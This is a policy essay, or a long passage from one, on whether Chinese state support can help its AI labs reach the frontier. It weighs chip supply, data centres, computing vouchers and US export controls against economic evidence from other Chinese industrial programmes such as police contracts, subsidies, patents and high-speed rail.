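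Huawei designs the Ascend processors, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. By ChinaTalk's count, China has acquired about 600,000 of the Ascend 910B and 650,000 of the newer 910C. On paper, a 910B has about a third of the performance of an Nvidia H100, and a 910C about three quarters. Chinese makers had 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, according to Chan, whereas Nvidia alone had at least 90 percent before 2023. The state's campaign has worked as industrial policy, though Washington unintentionally helped it a good deal.

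Manufacturing is the first limit. The most advanced factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which can draw very fine lines in one exposure. China can't buy EUV machines, so its factories use older equipment and expose the same layer several times. Each extra step can ruin the chip. If each one spoiled 2 percent of chips, twenty extra steps would ruin about a third of them. Even so, Chinese factories aim to raise their output of advanced chips fivefold within one or two years. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, but Chan expects commercial use to take years.

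Memory is the second limit. An AI processor needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it because it reads billions of parameters at each step. Wing VC's *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, an investor's analysis, argues that Chinese factories can make enough processors but that the supply of domestic memory limits Huawei's 2026 output to between 250,000 and 300,000 chips of the 910C class. Chan, by contrast, considers manufacturing the main bottleneck and reports that Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its new Ascend 950PR chips this year. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reports that Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue, up from $7.5 billion.

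The gap would remain under either forecast. At the 910C's rated speed, 250,000 to 300,000 chips equal about 190,000 to 230,000 H100-equivalents, and 750,000 chips equal about 580,000. OpenAI added roughly 1.36 million H100-equivalents in 2025.

### Cheap power, western data centres and vouchers

Chips also need data centres and electricity. In 2022 China's economic planning agency launched a programme called "Eastern Data, Western Computing", which sends computing work from the crowded coast to eight hubs and ten data-centre clusters, many of them inland. Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offer land, a cool climate and cheap electricity. American Affairs notes that a start-up in Shanghai can now train models in Inner Mongolia, and that the United States has no comparable national system.

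The plan makes technical sense for training. Chips in a cluster constantly exchange data, so the connections between them must be fast, but it hardly matters if the researchers are 2,000 kilometres away. However, cheap power saves little compared with the price of a server. If a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips draws 15 kilowatts and electricity costs 0.5 yuan per kilowatt-hour, a year of power costs about 66,000 yuan. The server itself costs about 19 million yuan in China. Electricity matters more for Huawei's systems, which make up for slower chips by connecting many of them and use more power for the same work.

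Cities also issue computing vouchers, which refund part of what a company pays to rent chips. The planning agency encouraged them in December 2023, and cities now compete to be generous:

| City | Refund | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 40 percent for Chinese-made chips, 30 percent for foreign ones | |
| Hangzhou | Up to 60 percent | Up to $1.1 million per voucher; 10 billion yuan over four years |
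| Shanghai | 80 percent of training fees | Also covers running models |

American Affairs reports that vouchers are usually worth $140,000 to $200,000. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed for V3, $200,000 pays for 100,000 hours, or less than 4 percent of V3's final training run. Hangzhou's maximum would pay for about a fifth of the run. These sums can help a small company adapt an existing model or test an idea, but they can't finance a frontier model.

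Hangzhou's whole budget is larger, at roughly $350 million a year. At the same price, that would buy about 175 million chip-hours, more than half of Corvino's estimate for all Chinese training. Giving the money to one or two strong labs could make a large difference to research, but spreading it over hundreds of companies suits adoption better.

### Idle data centres

Luong's figure of 20 to 30 percent use in some heavily subsidised regions is the clearest sign of waste. Corvino guesses that only 10 to 30 percent of all Chinese AI chips are working at any moment, but this isn't independent evidence of waste because the idle chips include those in transit, in new clusters that aren't yet running, or between training runs.

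Idle chips in different data centres can't simply be pooled into a training cluster, because in ordinary training the chips have to combine their results after each batch of text. For a model with a trillion parameters, this can mean sending about 2 terabytes of data, which would take 160 seconds over a 100-gigabit line between two cities. The chips would spend most of their time waiting. A small data centre with slow connections or several incompatible kinds of chip can still handle users' requests to a trained model, since each request needs only a few machines.

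Some of the western data centres were meant for better hardware. Quartz reported plans to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen of them, although the operators had no legal way to buy the chips. It's unclear how many arrived.

No public survey shows how much of China's idle computing capacity could support a large training run. The labs' behaviour suggests that little of it could. Moonshot has looked for chips in Indonesia and Europe, at considerable cost and legal risk, which it would be unlikely to do if a suitable cluster were idle in Guizhou.

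### Training and serving on Huawei chips

Huawei and its partners trained PanGu-α on Ascend chips in 2021, but the run was too short to test whether Ascend clusters could sustain frontier training for months.

DeepSeek's experience in 2025 was a better test, and it went badly. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026) cites industry reports that, after R1, Chinese authorities pushed the company to train its next reasoning model, R2, on Chinese chips. DeepSeek reportedly ran into unstable performance, slow connections between chips and limitations in CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's programming tools. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that these problems had delayed R2, and that DeepSeek had returned to Nvidia chips for training while using Huawei chips to run the model. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed this account, but it is consistent with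 the company's releases, which included no model called R2 that year.

V4 went better, at least for serving (running a finished model for users). DeepSeek tested its method for overlapping computing and communication on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, with similar gains. Counterpoint Research calls V4 "China's clearest test of non-NVIDIA AI progress". The Commission's bulletin, published three weeks before V4, mentioned reports that DeepSeek had relied on chips from Huawei and Cambricon. But a model that runs well on Huawei's Ascend chips may still have been pre-trained on Nvidia hardware, and the tests don't show which chips DeepSeek used to pre-train V4.

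Chinese chips can help research indirectly if labs use them to serve models to users. Junyang Lin says serving takes up most of Chinese labs' computing power, so a lab that moves it to Ascend chips can use its Nvidia chips for experiments. Moonshot, for example, had to stop accepting new subscribers after K3's launch because it lacked capacity, as DIGITIMES reported in *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026). This indirect benefit is probably the best argument that the state's chip programme already supports model research. How much it helps depends on how many Nvidia chips a lab can free up and how many engineers it has to take off other work to adapt the model.

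The pressure to buy Chinese chips has also kept the labs from getting good foreign ones. In July 2025 the United States again allowed sales of Nvidia's H20, but China then restricted imports, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale*. In May 2026 American officials approved sales of the more powerful H200 to about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, but Forkast reported that the deals stalled because the buyers also needed clearance from Chinese regulators.

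Tom's Hardware describes Beijing as having to choose between supporting its chipmakers and keeping its AI companies competitive. If every lab could buy H200s freely, Huawei would have fewer customers and less money to develop better chips. Officials may be right to accept slower model research now in return for a secure supply of chips in the 2030s. Beijing's vouchers are a milder form of the same policy because, unlike a block on imports, they let labs choose foreign computing. After the refund, a lab pays 60 percent of the price of Chinese computing and 70 percent of the price of foreign computing, so it should still choose Nvidia if, at pre-refund prices, a yuan buys at least 17 percent more computing from Nvidia chips than from Chinese ones.

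### American controls and chips abroad

American controls have changed repeatedly, and after most changes Chinese developers found another source:

| Date | American measure | What Chinese developers turned to |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts the A100 and other fast chips | A800 and H800, with slower connections between chips |
| October 2023 | Restricts the A800 and H800 | H20, with about 15 percent of the H200's computing speed; smuggled chips |
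| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20, until July | Smuggled and rented chips, Ascend |
| December 2025 to May 2026 | Permits some H200 sales | H200s, subject to Chinese approval |
| November 2026 | Restricts overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies | Not yet clear |

Smuggling grew after 2023. Epoch AI found allegations in court cases and press investigations covering almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and assumes most smuggling goes undetected. Trade records also suggest smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Selling these chips isn't illegal inside China, so the authorities tolerate the trade, but there is no good evidence that they organise it.

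Renting chips abroad was generally legal until this November, and by ChinaTalk's estimate it was China's largest source of computing power. Despite ChinaTalk's doubts, the delay in sending data over long distances seems unlikely to prevent Chinese developers from using rented chips for large training runs, because the delay between Beijing and Malaysia doesn't slow the connections inside a Malaysian data centre. Chinese rules on sending user data abroad are a more likely obstacle. Moonshot reportedly wanted European data centre capacity mainly for serving models but also asked about training clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

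The new rule is meant to keep companies from using remote access to get around limits on shipping chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that anyone who supplies advanced American chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

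"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits it works with. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates 790 million units with about 50,000 H100s, so the new limit is about 760 H100s. Pre-training K3 on that many would take between one and two and a half years. The rule adds up facilities that share their work over a network, so a lab couldn't avoid the limit by renting a little in each of many data centres and linking them. Without sharing work, the facilities couldn't train one model together in the usual way.

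As a result, Moonshot abandoned a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia that same week, as The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reported. The size of the deal shows how much computing power the state would have to replace. At October's rental price of $7.72 an hour for a B300, quoted by The Business Times, $150 million would have bought about 19 million chip-hours. If each Blackwell chip does the work of 2.5 H100s, that is enough for roughly three to seven pre-training runs of K3's size. The deal was also worth more than 130 times Hangzhou's largest voucher.

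Moonshot may have some Blackwell chips in China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg obtained documents describing a deal to rent 32 servers with B300 chips there, which Moonshot disputes. With eight chips each, those servers would hold only 256 chips.

The most direct evidence on whether the state can supply enough is a forecast reported in The Business Times. Without overseas computing power, Moonshot's major releases would come a year or more apart instead of six months. This suggests that chips in China could not fully replace the ones abroad. The sources are anonymous, and the forecast assumes a complete cut-off, which licences or evasion may prevent. But the sources know the company, and they expect the delay even though one of Moonshot's shareholders is a state-owned telecom operator that could rent it computing power.

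The controls may help China's chipmakers in the long run, but a lab can't run its next experiment on a chip that Huawei will make in 2029. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) expect the new rule to reduce access to chips in the short term and give Beijing another reason to speed up its own chip development. Chan makes the same argument about the earlier controls.

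### Did scarcity make the labs more inventive?

Some observers think the chip shortage helped Chinese research. Chan says efficiency is a much more central aim for Chinese labs than for American ones, "largely out of necessity". One efficiency technique is quantisation, which stores a model's parameters as less precise numbers. A trillion parameters need 2 terabytes at 16 bits each, but half a terabyte at 4 bits. Moonshot designed Kimi K2 Thinking to work at 4 bits from the start so that it needs fewer chips to run.

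Jin and colleagues offer statistical support, though it is better evidence that research changed direction than that it became more inventive. Most of the topics that grew after the 2022 controls, such as compression, cheaper fine-tuning and running models on small devices, make models cheaper to use or adapt rather than better at the frontier. Jin and colleagues also counted forks, the copies that programmers make of open software to change it. Around major American policy events, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per Chinese language-model project and by 0.012 per American one. This suggests that Chinese programmers turned to software that nobody could take away from them, a sensible precaution, but it doesn't show that they discovered more.

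American labs also have good reasons to be efficient, since a method that halves the cost of training lets even a rich lab train twice as much for the same money. Google developed mixture-of-experts models, and Keller Jordan's group published Muon, without a national shortage of chips. Efficiency gains also spread between labs. If K3's recipe really is 2.5 times as efficient as K2's, American developers can read the technical report and use the same ideas on far larger clusters.

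Scarce computing power also makes efficient methods harder to find, because testing them takes computing power. Every idea in V4 and K3 needed trial runs, and a lab with few chips has to drop some ideas before it knows whether they work. The shortage probably led Chinese labs to sparse attention and smaller caches sooner, while reducing how much research they could do.

Lin's complaint about the shortage and DeepSeek's larger fundraising target, set partly to pay for Nvidia servers, suggest that the developers need more chips. Even Moonshot, whose K3 is the best example of efficient design, was planning a much larger successor within two weeks of K3's launch. According to *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026), the company was looking for more Blackwell chips to train that model.

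## What do other state programmes in China show?

Other Chinese programmes suggest that the state helps most when it supplies something companies can't get elsewhere, or when everyone already knows what they are trying to build. Cash subsidies have a much poorer record. Too few companies develop frontier models for a fair comparison between those with state support and those without. Other programmes reached hundreds or thousands of companies, which gives economists a comparison group. None of these programmes targeted large language models, so applying the results to them requires some care.

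### Police video and commercial software

Face-recognition companies clearly gained from working for the Chinese state. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, identified 7,837 of these companies and searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for their names. A company that analyses street video for the police can train its software on that video, then reuse what the software has learned in a commercial product, such as a program that tracks shoppers in a store.

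Companies that win police contracts differ from those that don't, so the economists compared police contractors with one another. About 900 companies had a public security agency as their first government customer. The economists classed 387 of these first contracts as data-rich, because the agency's area had more surveillance cameras per person than the median, and the other 532 as data-scarce. They estimated the effect of the data by subtracting the change in companies' output after data-scarce contracts from the change after data-rich ones, allowing for fixed differences between companies and for trends that affected them all.

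Three years after their first contract, companies with data-scarce contracts had added about 5.8 commercial software products, while those with data-rich contracts had added about 7.7. The difference of 1.9 is 20 percent of what the average police contractor had produced before its first contract. Companies with data-rich contracts also wrote 2.9 more products for government, so they did not make their commercial gains by doing less work for the state.

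The companies with data-rich contracts were older and had more capital, which might have helped them grow faster anyway. But the two groups had followed similar trends before the contracts. The result also held when the economists left out Beijing and Shanghai, and when they left out contracts from a company's home province, where its political connections would matter most.

The main limit of the study by Beraja and colleagues as evidence about research is that it measures software products. They counted entries in the government's software register, which a neural network sorted by intended customer with a median accuracy of 72 percent. A new program for shops may contain no new method. The companies did release more software that recognises faces in video, which is technically harder than recognising them in photographs, but that is still product development.

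The police also had footage that no company could have filmed. Developers of language models can collect most of their text from the internet without a government contract. Official data might help more with specialised models, such as medical ones. Yang and Zhang report in *China's approach to scaling AI could determine who wins* that China's National Data Bureau has issued guidelines to promote high-quality training datasets. This policy resembles the police contracts only if the datasets contain something developers can't already get.

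### Government funds as investors

The same three economists later worked with Wenwei Peng to trace state money into AI companies in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024). Most government funds invest through other funds, so the team followed 1,863 government funds through as many as four layers of ownership. They found that $184 billion had reached 9,623 AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

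Government funds chose companies with weaker records. At the time of investment, privately backed companies had produced three times as much AI software as government-backed ones. By the end of 2023, the government-backed companies had increased their output by around 500 percent, growing faster than the privately backed ones.

A high growth rate is easier to reach from a low base, though. A company that goes from 2 products to 12 grows by 500 percent, while one that goes from 6 to 30 grows by only 400 percent but adds more than twice as many products. The privately backed companies still produced more in total.

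Government funds may also have attracted private money. Among companies founded after 2010 that received both government and private investment, about 71 percent received the government money first. Private investors were more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the company directly than when the government money had arrived through another fund, especially if the company had produced little software. Beraja and colleagues think private investors took the government's choice as a sign of promise. Investors may equally have valued the company's connections, and the 71 percent figure may simply reflect government funds investing at an earlier stage.

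The comparison is descriptive, so it can't show how the same companies would have done without state money. The economists want more evidence on whether the results justify the spending. They also define AI companies very broadly, counting any firm whose registration mentions terms such as "big data" or "automation". At the frontier, though, private money often came before state money. DeepSeek's private backers, for example, had paid for years of research before a state fund bought shares.

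### Subsidies and productivity

Companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges have had to disclose their direct government subsidies since 2007. The total rose from $4 billion that year to $29 billion in 2018. Branstetter, Li and Ren (2022), in *Picking Winners?*, used these disclosures to test whether subsidies made companies more productive. For each industry, they estimated

y = α + βl + γk + δm + ε,

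where y is a company's sales, l its number of workers, k its assets and m its spending on materials and services, all in logarithms. The remainder, ε, is productivity: the part of sales that the company's inputs do not explain.

Chinese government subsidies went to larger and more profitable companies, but also to less productive ones, according to *Do Government Subsidies Promote Productivity Growth in China?*, a study summary from SCCEI at Stanford University. Size was the most important factor in which companies received them. After companies received the money, their productivity fell slightly. Subsidies labelled as support for research and innovation had no detectable effect on productivity, or even on how much the companies spent on research.

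One reason may be that a company can use a research grant for work it would have done anyway and spend its own money on something else. Branstetter and colleagues also found in interviews that many companies pay brokers to find and apply for subsidies. Managers at these companies may not know what the money was meant to achieve.

Officials may give money to companies that are already in trouble, so the study does not prove that subsidies harm productivity. It covers only direct payments, and the largest category of payments had no useful description. A three-year window is also short for research. None of the four leading Chinese model developers was in the sample, because Alibaba's shares trade in New York and Hong Kong and the other three did not yet exist in 2018.

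Other research on Chinese subsidies found a less negative effect on innovation. Howell (2017), in *Picking 'winners' in China*, compared subsidised companies with similar unsubsidised ones and found that subsidies lowered economic performance but promoted domestic innovation in higher-technology industries. A government that mainly wants new technology might accept that trade-off.

The method of comparison can also change the result. Branstetter and colleagues describe two evaluations of Innofund, a state fund for small technology companies. Guo, Guo and Jiang matched recipients with similar companies and found that the grants led to more patents, exports and sales of new products. Wang, Li and Furman used the fund's internal records to compare applicants just above and just below the cut-off for a grant, and found no effect on patents or survival. The second result is more convincing because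 companies on either side of the cut-off are probably much alike, whereas matching can miss qualities that officials saw in the applications.

### What patents can and can't measure

China's share of the world's AI patents grew from almost nothing in the early 2000s to a clear majority in 2021 and 2022, according to Liu, Moshirian and colleagues in *Innovation Policies and Inventors’ Productivity*. Yet when ChatGPT came out, Chinese developers turned out to be well behind, so a country can evidently lead in patents without being at the frontier. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, found that the two countries' AI patents were converging in number and technical direction, but that Chinese patents relied heavily on American frontier technology, while American patents relied much less on Chinese inventions.

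Liu and colleagues studied the novelty of AI patents, not just their number. They followed inventors in 42 countries before and after each country adopted a national AI policy, and compared them with inventors in countries that had not adopted one. They treated a patent as novel if its text differed from that of other AI patents from the same period. Such patents are more likely than others to become breakthroughs, but also more likely never to be cited.

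After a policy began, inventors filed a larger number of novel patents, and these made up a larger share of their work. They filed fewer patents overall than the comparison group, and their patents received fewer citations on average. Output started to recover after three years, particularly for breakthroughs. This suggests that governments can get researchers to try riskier ideas, but that doing so reduces output in the short term.

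The finding is an average over many countries, and it held when the researchers left out both China and the United States. It may depend on how a government spends its money. Liu and colleagues note that the United States and Britain put more emphasis on research grants and fellowships, while China concentrated on funding companies, venture capital and infrastructure. A patent can also have unusual wording without containing an unusual idea.

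China has also designated cities as AI pilot zones, beginning with Beijing in February 2019. Because cities joined at different times, researchers can compare companies in a new zone with companies in cities that had not joined. *Artificial intelligence policy and the distortion of green innovation* uses this design for zones devoted to AI applications, with data on listed companies from 2011 to 2023. It measures the balance between low-value environmental patents and real inventions, which is more informative than a simple patent count but has little to do with model research.

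Pilot zones are also hard to evaluate because officials do not choose cities at random. Beijing already had Tsinghua University, Peking University and many of the country's best AI researchers. A comparison has to separate the effect of the zone from the effect of those advantages.

The studies measure quite different things:

| Study | What the researchers measured | Kind of outcome |
|---|---|---|
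| Beraja and colleagues, police contracts | Software releases | Products |
| Beraja and colleagues, government funds | Software releases and later private investment | Products and finance |
| Branstetter and colleagues | Productivity, research spending and jobs | Business performance and research inputs |
| Liu and colleagues | Number, citations and novelty of patents | Patents, with novelty as a rough sign of exploratory research |
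| Fang and colleagues | Number, direction and technological sources of patents | Patents |

None of them would register a new attention mechanism or training algorithm unless someone patented it or sold it as a product. Chinese labs have mostly shared these methods through papers and open models.

### High-speed trains and petrol cars

Case studies can show how coordination works inside an industry, which the statistics mostly leave out. Chen and Tang (2025), in *When China’s Industrial Policy Works — and When It Doesn’t*, compare high-speed trains, a Chinese success, with conventional cars, which they consider a failure. The state had prioritised both industries and supported them for years.

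Before 2004, Chinese manufacturers could not build trains that ran faster than 200 kilometres an hour. The Ministry of Railways changed this by controlling who bought trains and on what terms. In 2005 it merged 41 local railway bureaus into 18 regional ones and took over their right to buy trains. Foreign manufacturers then had only one customer in China, and they could sell to it only through joint ventures with Chinese companies. If the Chinese partner failed to master the technology, the ministry refused to pay.

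This gave China great bargaining power. In the deal with the German company Siemens, the price per train fell from 350 million to 250 million yuan, and the technology fee from 390 million to 80 million euros. The ministry then had three Chinese manufacturers compete on technical goals, while profit margins of about 15 percent left them money for research. It also brought in 25 universities. When wheels on one company's imported design kept breaking, university researchers built a model of the forces involved and helped fix the problem. By 2015 China had its own train that could run at 350 kilometres an hour.

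No agency had comparable power over cars. The central government wanted a few large manufacturers, but local governments ignored the plan and founded their own. China had roughly 120 carmakers between 1994 and 2014. They bid against one another for foreign technology, and most were too small to pay for much research. In 2001, 60 percent made fewer than 5,000 vehicles. Foreign companies still accounted for about 80 percent of the value of engines made in China between 2004 and 2013.

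Chen and Tang conclude that industrial policy needs a powerful lead agency to succeed. Two cases are not enough to establish that, and these two also differ in other ways, since a ministry can be the only buyer of trains while millions of people choose their own cars. Electric cars also raise doubts about the theory. Yang and Zhang describe private companies in a fierce price war, with BYD becoming the world's largest maker. The state supported that industry too, but was not its only buyer. Chen and Tang say their finding applies more to latecomer industries with complex technology, high capital costs and few producers.

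State support doesn't guarantee innovation, even when the product is well understood. Branstetter and colleagues report that a study of Chinese shipbuilding by Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur found that subsidies greatly increased output and market share but did little for innovation or long-term profits.

### When does coordination help invention?

These cases fit the argument that coordination works best when the target is known, the work can be divided, and scale is decisive. High-speed rail met all three conditions. Officials knew from foreign trains what was possible, so they could write the required speed into a contract. A train has more than 40,000 parts, which different companies can make. A national network brought enough orders to justify the investment.

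Coordination works worse when nobody knows which idea will succeed. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A single attempt at a well-understood technology might have a 90 percent chance of success. A second attempt raises the chance only to 99 percent, so it makes sense to do the job once, properly. If the idea is uncertain, a single attempt might have a 10 percent chance. When ten laboratories each try a different idea of this kind, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65 percent. Pooling their budgets into a single attempt would be better only if it raised that attempt's chance above 65 percent.

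The calculation somewhat overstates the advantage of competition. Laboratories that read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts aren't independent. The calculation also assumes that a tenth of the budget is enough for a serious attempt.

Frontier AI involves both kinds of work. Advanced chips, memory and data centres are much like trains because others have already built them, thousands of suppliers can share the work, and scale matters a great deal. If the Chinese state can help AI the way the Ministry of Railways helped trains, it is probably by supporting this infrastructure.

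Model research is only partly like this, even for a follower. A Chinese lab knows from American releases that a capability is possible, and often roughly how to train for it, which removes much of the risk. But Chinese labs have had to work out many of the details themselves, because China can't make OpenAI or Anthropic hand over technology in return for orders, as the ministry could with Siemens. More than one approach has worked. DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 took the design of DeepSeek V3 in different directions, and a committee in 2024 would have had little basis for choosing between them.

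A country in the lead has no competitor's model to show that the next idea will work, so a national programme that commits to a single approach may spend years on the wrong one. The results on novel patents suggest that a government can still help by paying for many risky attempts.

The best counterargument is that the next step may already be known, if it is to make the same kind of model larger. According to American Affairs, the chief executives of Moonshot and Z.ai both aim to reach artificial general intelligence by scaling up language models. If they are right, developing frontier AI is more like building a railway than it looks, and a government that could assemble enough chips would have a real advantage. Other Chinese researchers expect more from AI that learns by acting in the physical world, and the central government has not chosen between these views.

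### One national effort or many laboratories?

China's shortage of computing power is the main reason to pool resources. Corvino estimates that all AI training in China needs about 128,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100. Divided equally among ten developers, that would be about 13,000 each, enough to pre-train a model like K3 but not to run many large experiments at once. The carmakers had a similar problem, with too many companies sharing too little money. A single national laboratory could test ideas at a larger scale, and its researchers would not have to repeat one another's work.

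But pooling would not bring China level with the United States, where OpenAI alone has far more computing power for research. Beijing also could not easily collect many of the best chips that Chinese companies use for a national project, because they are smuggled or in rented data centres abroad.

In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) argues for competition. Three companies largely make up the American frontier, while dozens of Chinese companies build competitive models, so China still has others if one or two fail. Good models can also come from unexpected places. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and the phone maker Xiaomi released its first MiMo models only in 2025.

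Gul's most striking example is Meituan, a food-delivery company that released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026 after training it entirely on Chinese chips. A year earlier, DeepSeek had reportedly tried to do the same and gone back to Nvidia. Officials setting up a national laboratory in 2025 would have been unlikely to give the task to Meituan.

However, Gul measures success partly by use. LongCat reached the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers pay to use models, and Xiaomi's models at one point handled nearly a fifth of its traffic. Customers may choose a model because it is cheap, so these figures don't show that the models are close to the frontier. Having many companies also doesn't guarantee a variety of ideas, since many may be trying much the same thing.

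The state is partly responsible for the number of companies. American Affairs describes rivalry between local governments as a central part of the Chinese system. Provinces that want money from national funds usually have to add their own. Local officials earn promotion through visible achievements in industries Beijing prioritises, so they compete for companies and copy policies that have worked elsewhere. The Chinese state therefore coordinates partly by making local governments compete, which means coordination and competition are not simple alternatives.

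This rivalry rewards quick and visible results, which suits adoption better than research. A mayor who hopes for promotion within a few years has little reason to support an experiment that may take ten. Hangzhou, for example, pays 1 million yuan to a company that makes a model open-source and 5 million yuan for AI products used in manufacturing and heavy industry.

Yang and Zhang, who compare the Chinese state to a digital platform, reach a similar judgement about the system as a whole. They measure its success by falling costs and wider use rather than company profits. The system gave China more than 80 percent of the solar-panel supply chain, although many of the manufacturers are struggling financially. Yang and Zhang also warn of overcapacity and waste, and think the United States is often better at producing breakthroughs.

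A government could pool computing power without merging the laboratories. China's industry ministry is working on a national computing grid to connect data centres and standardise their equipment, according to Yang and Zhang. Scattered data centres cannot easily train one very large model together, but each could run smaller experiments. The grid would help research most if the laboratories chose those experiments. Similarly, in the face-recognition programme, the police supplied the video and companies decided what else to build with it.
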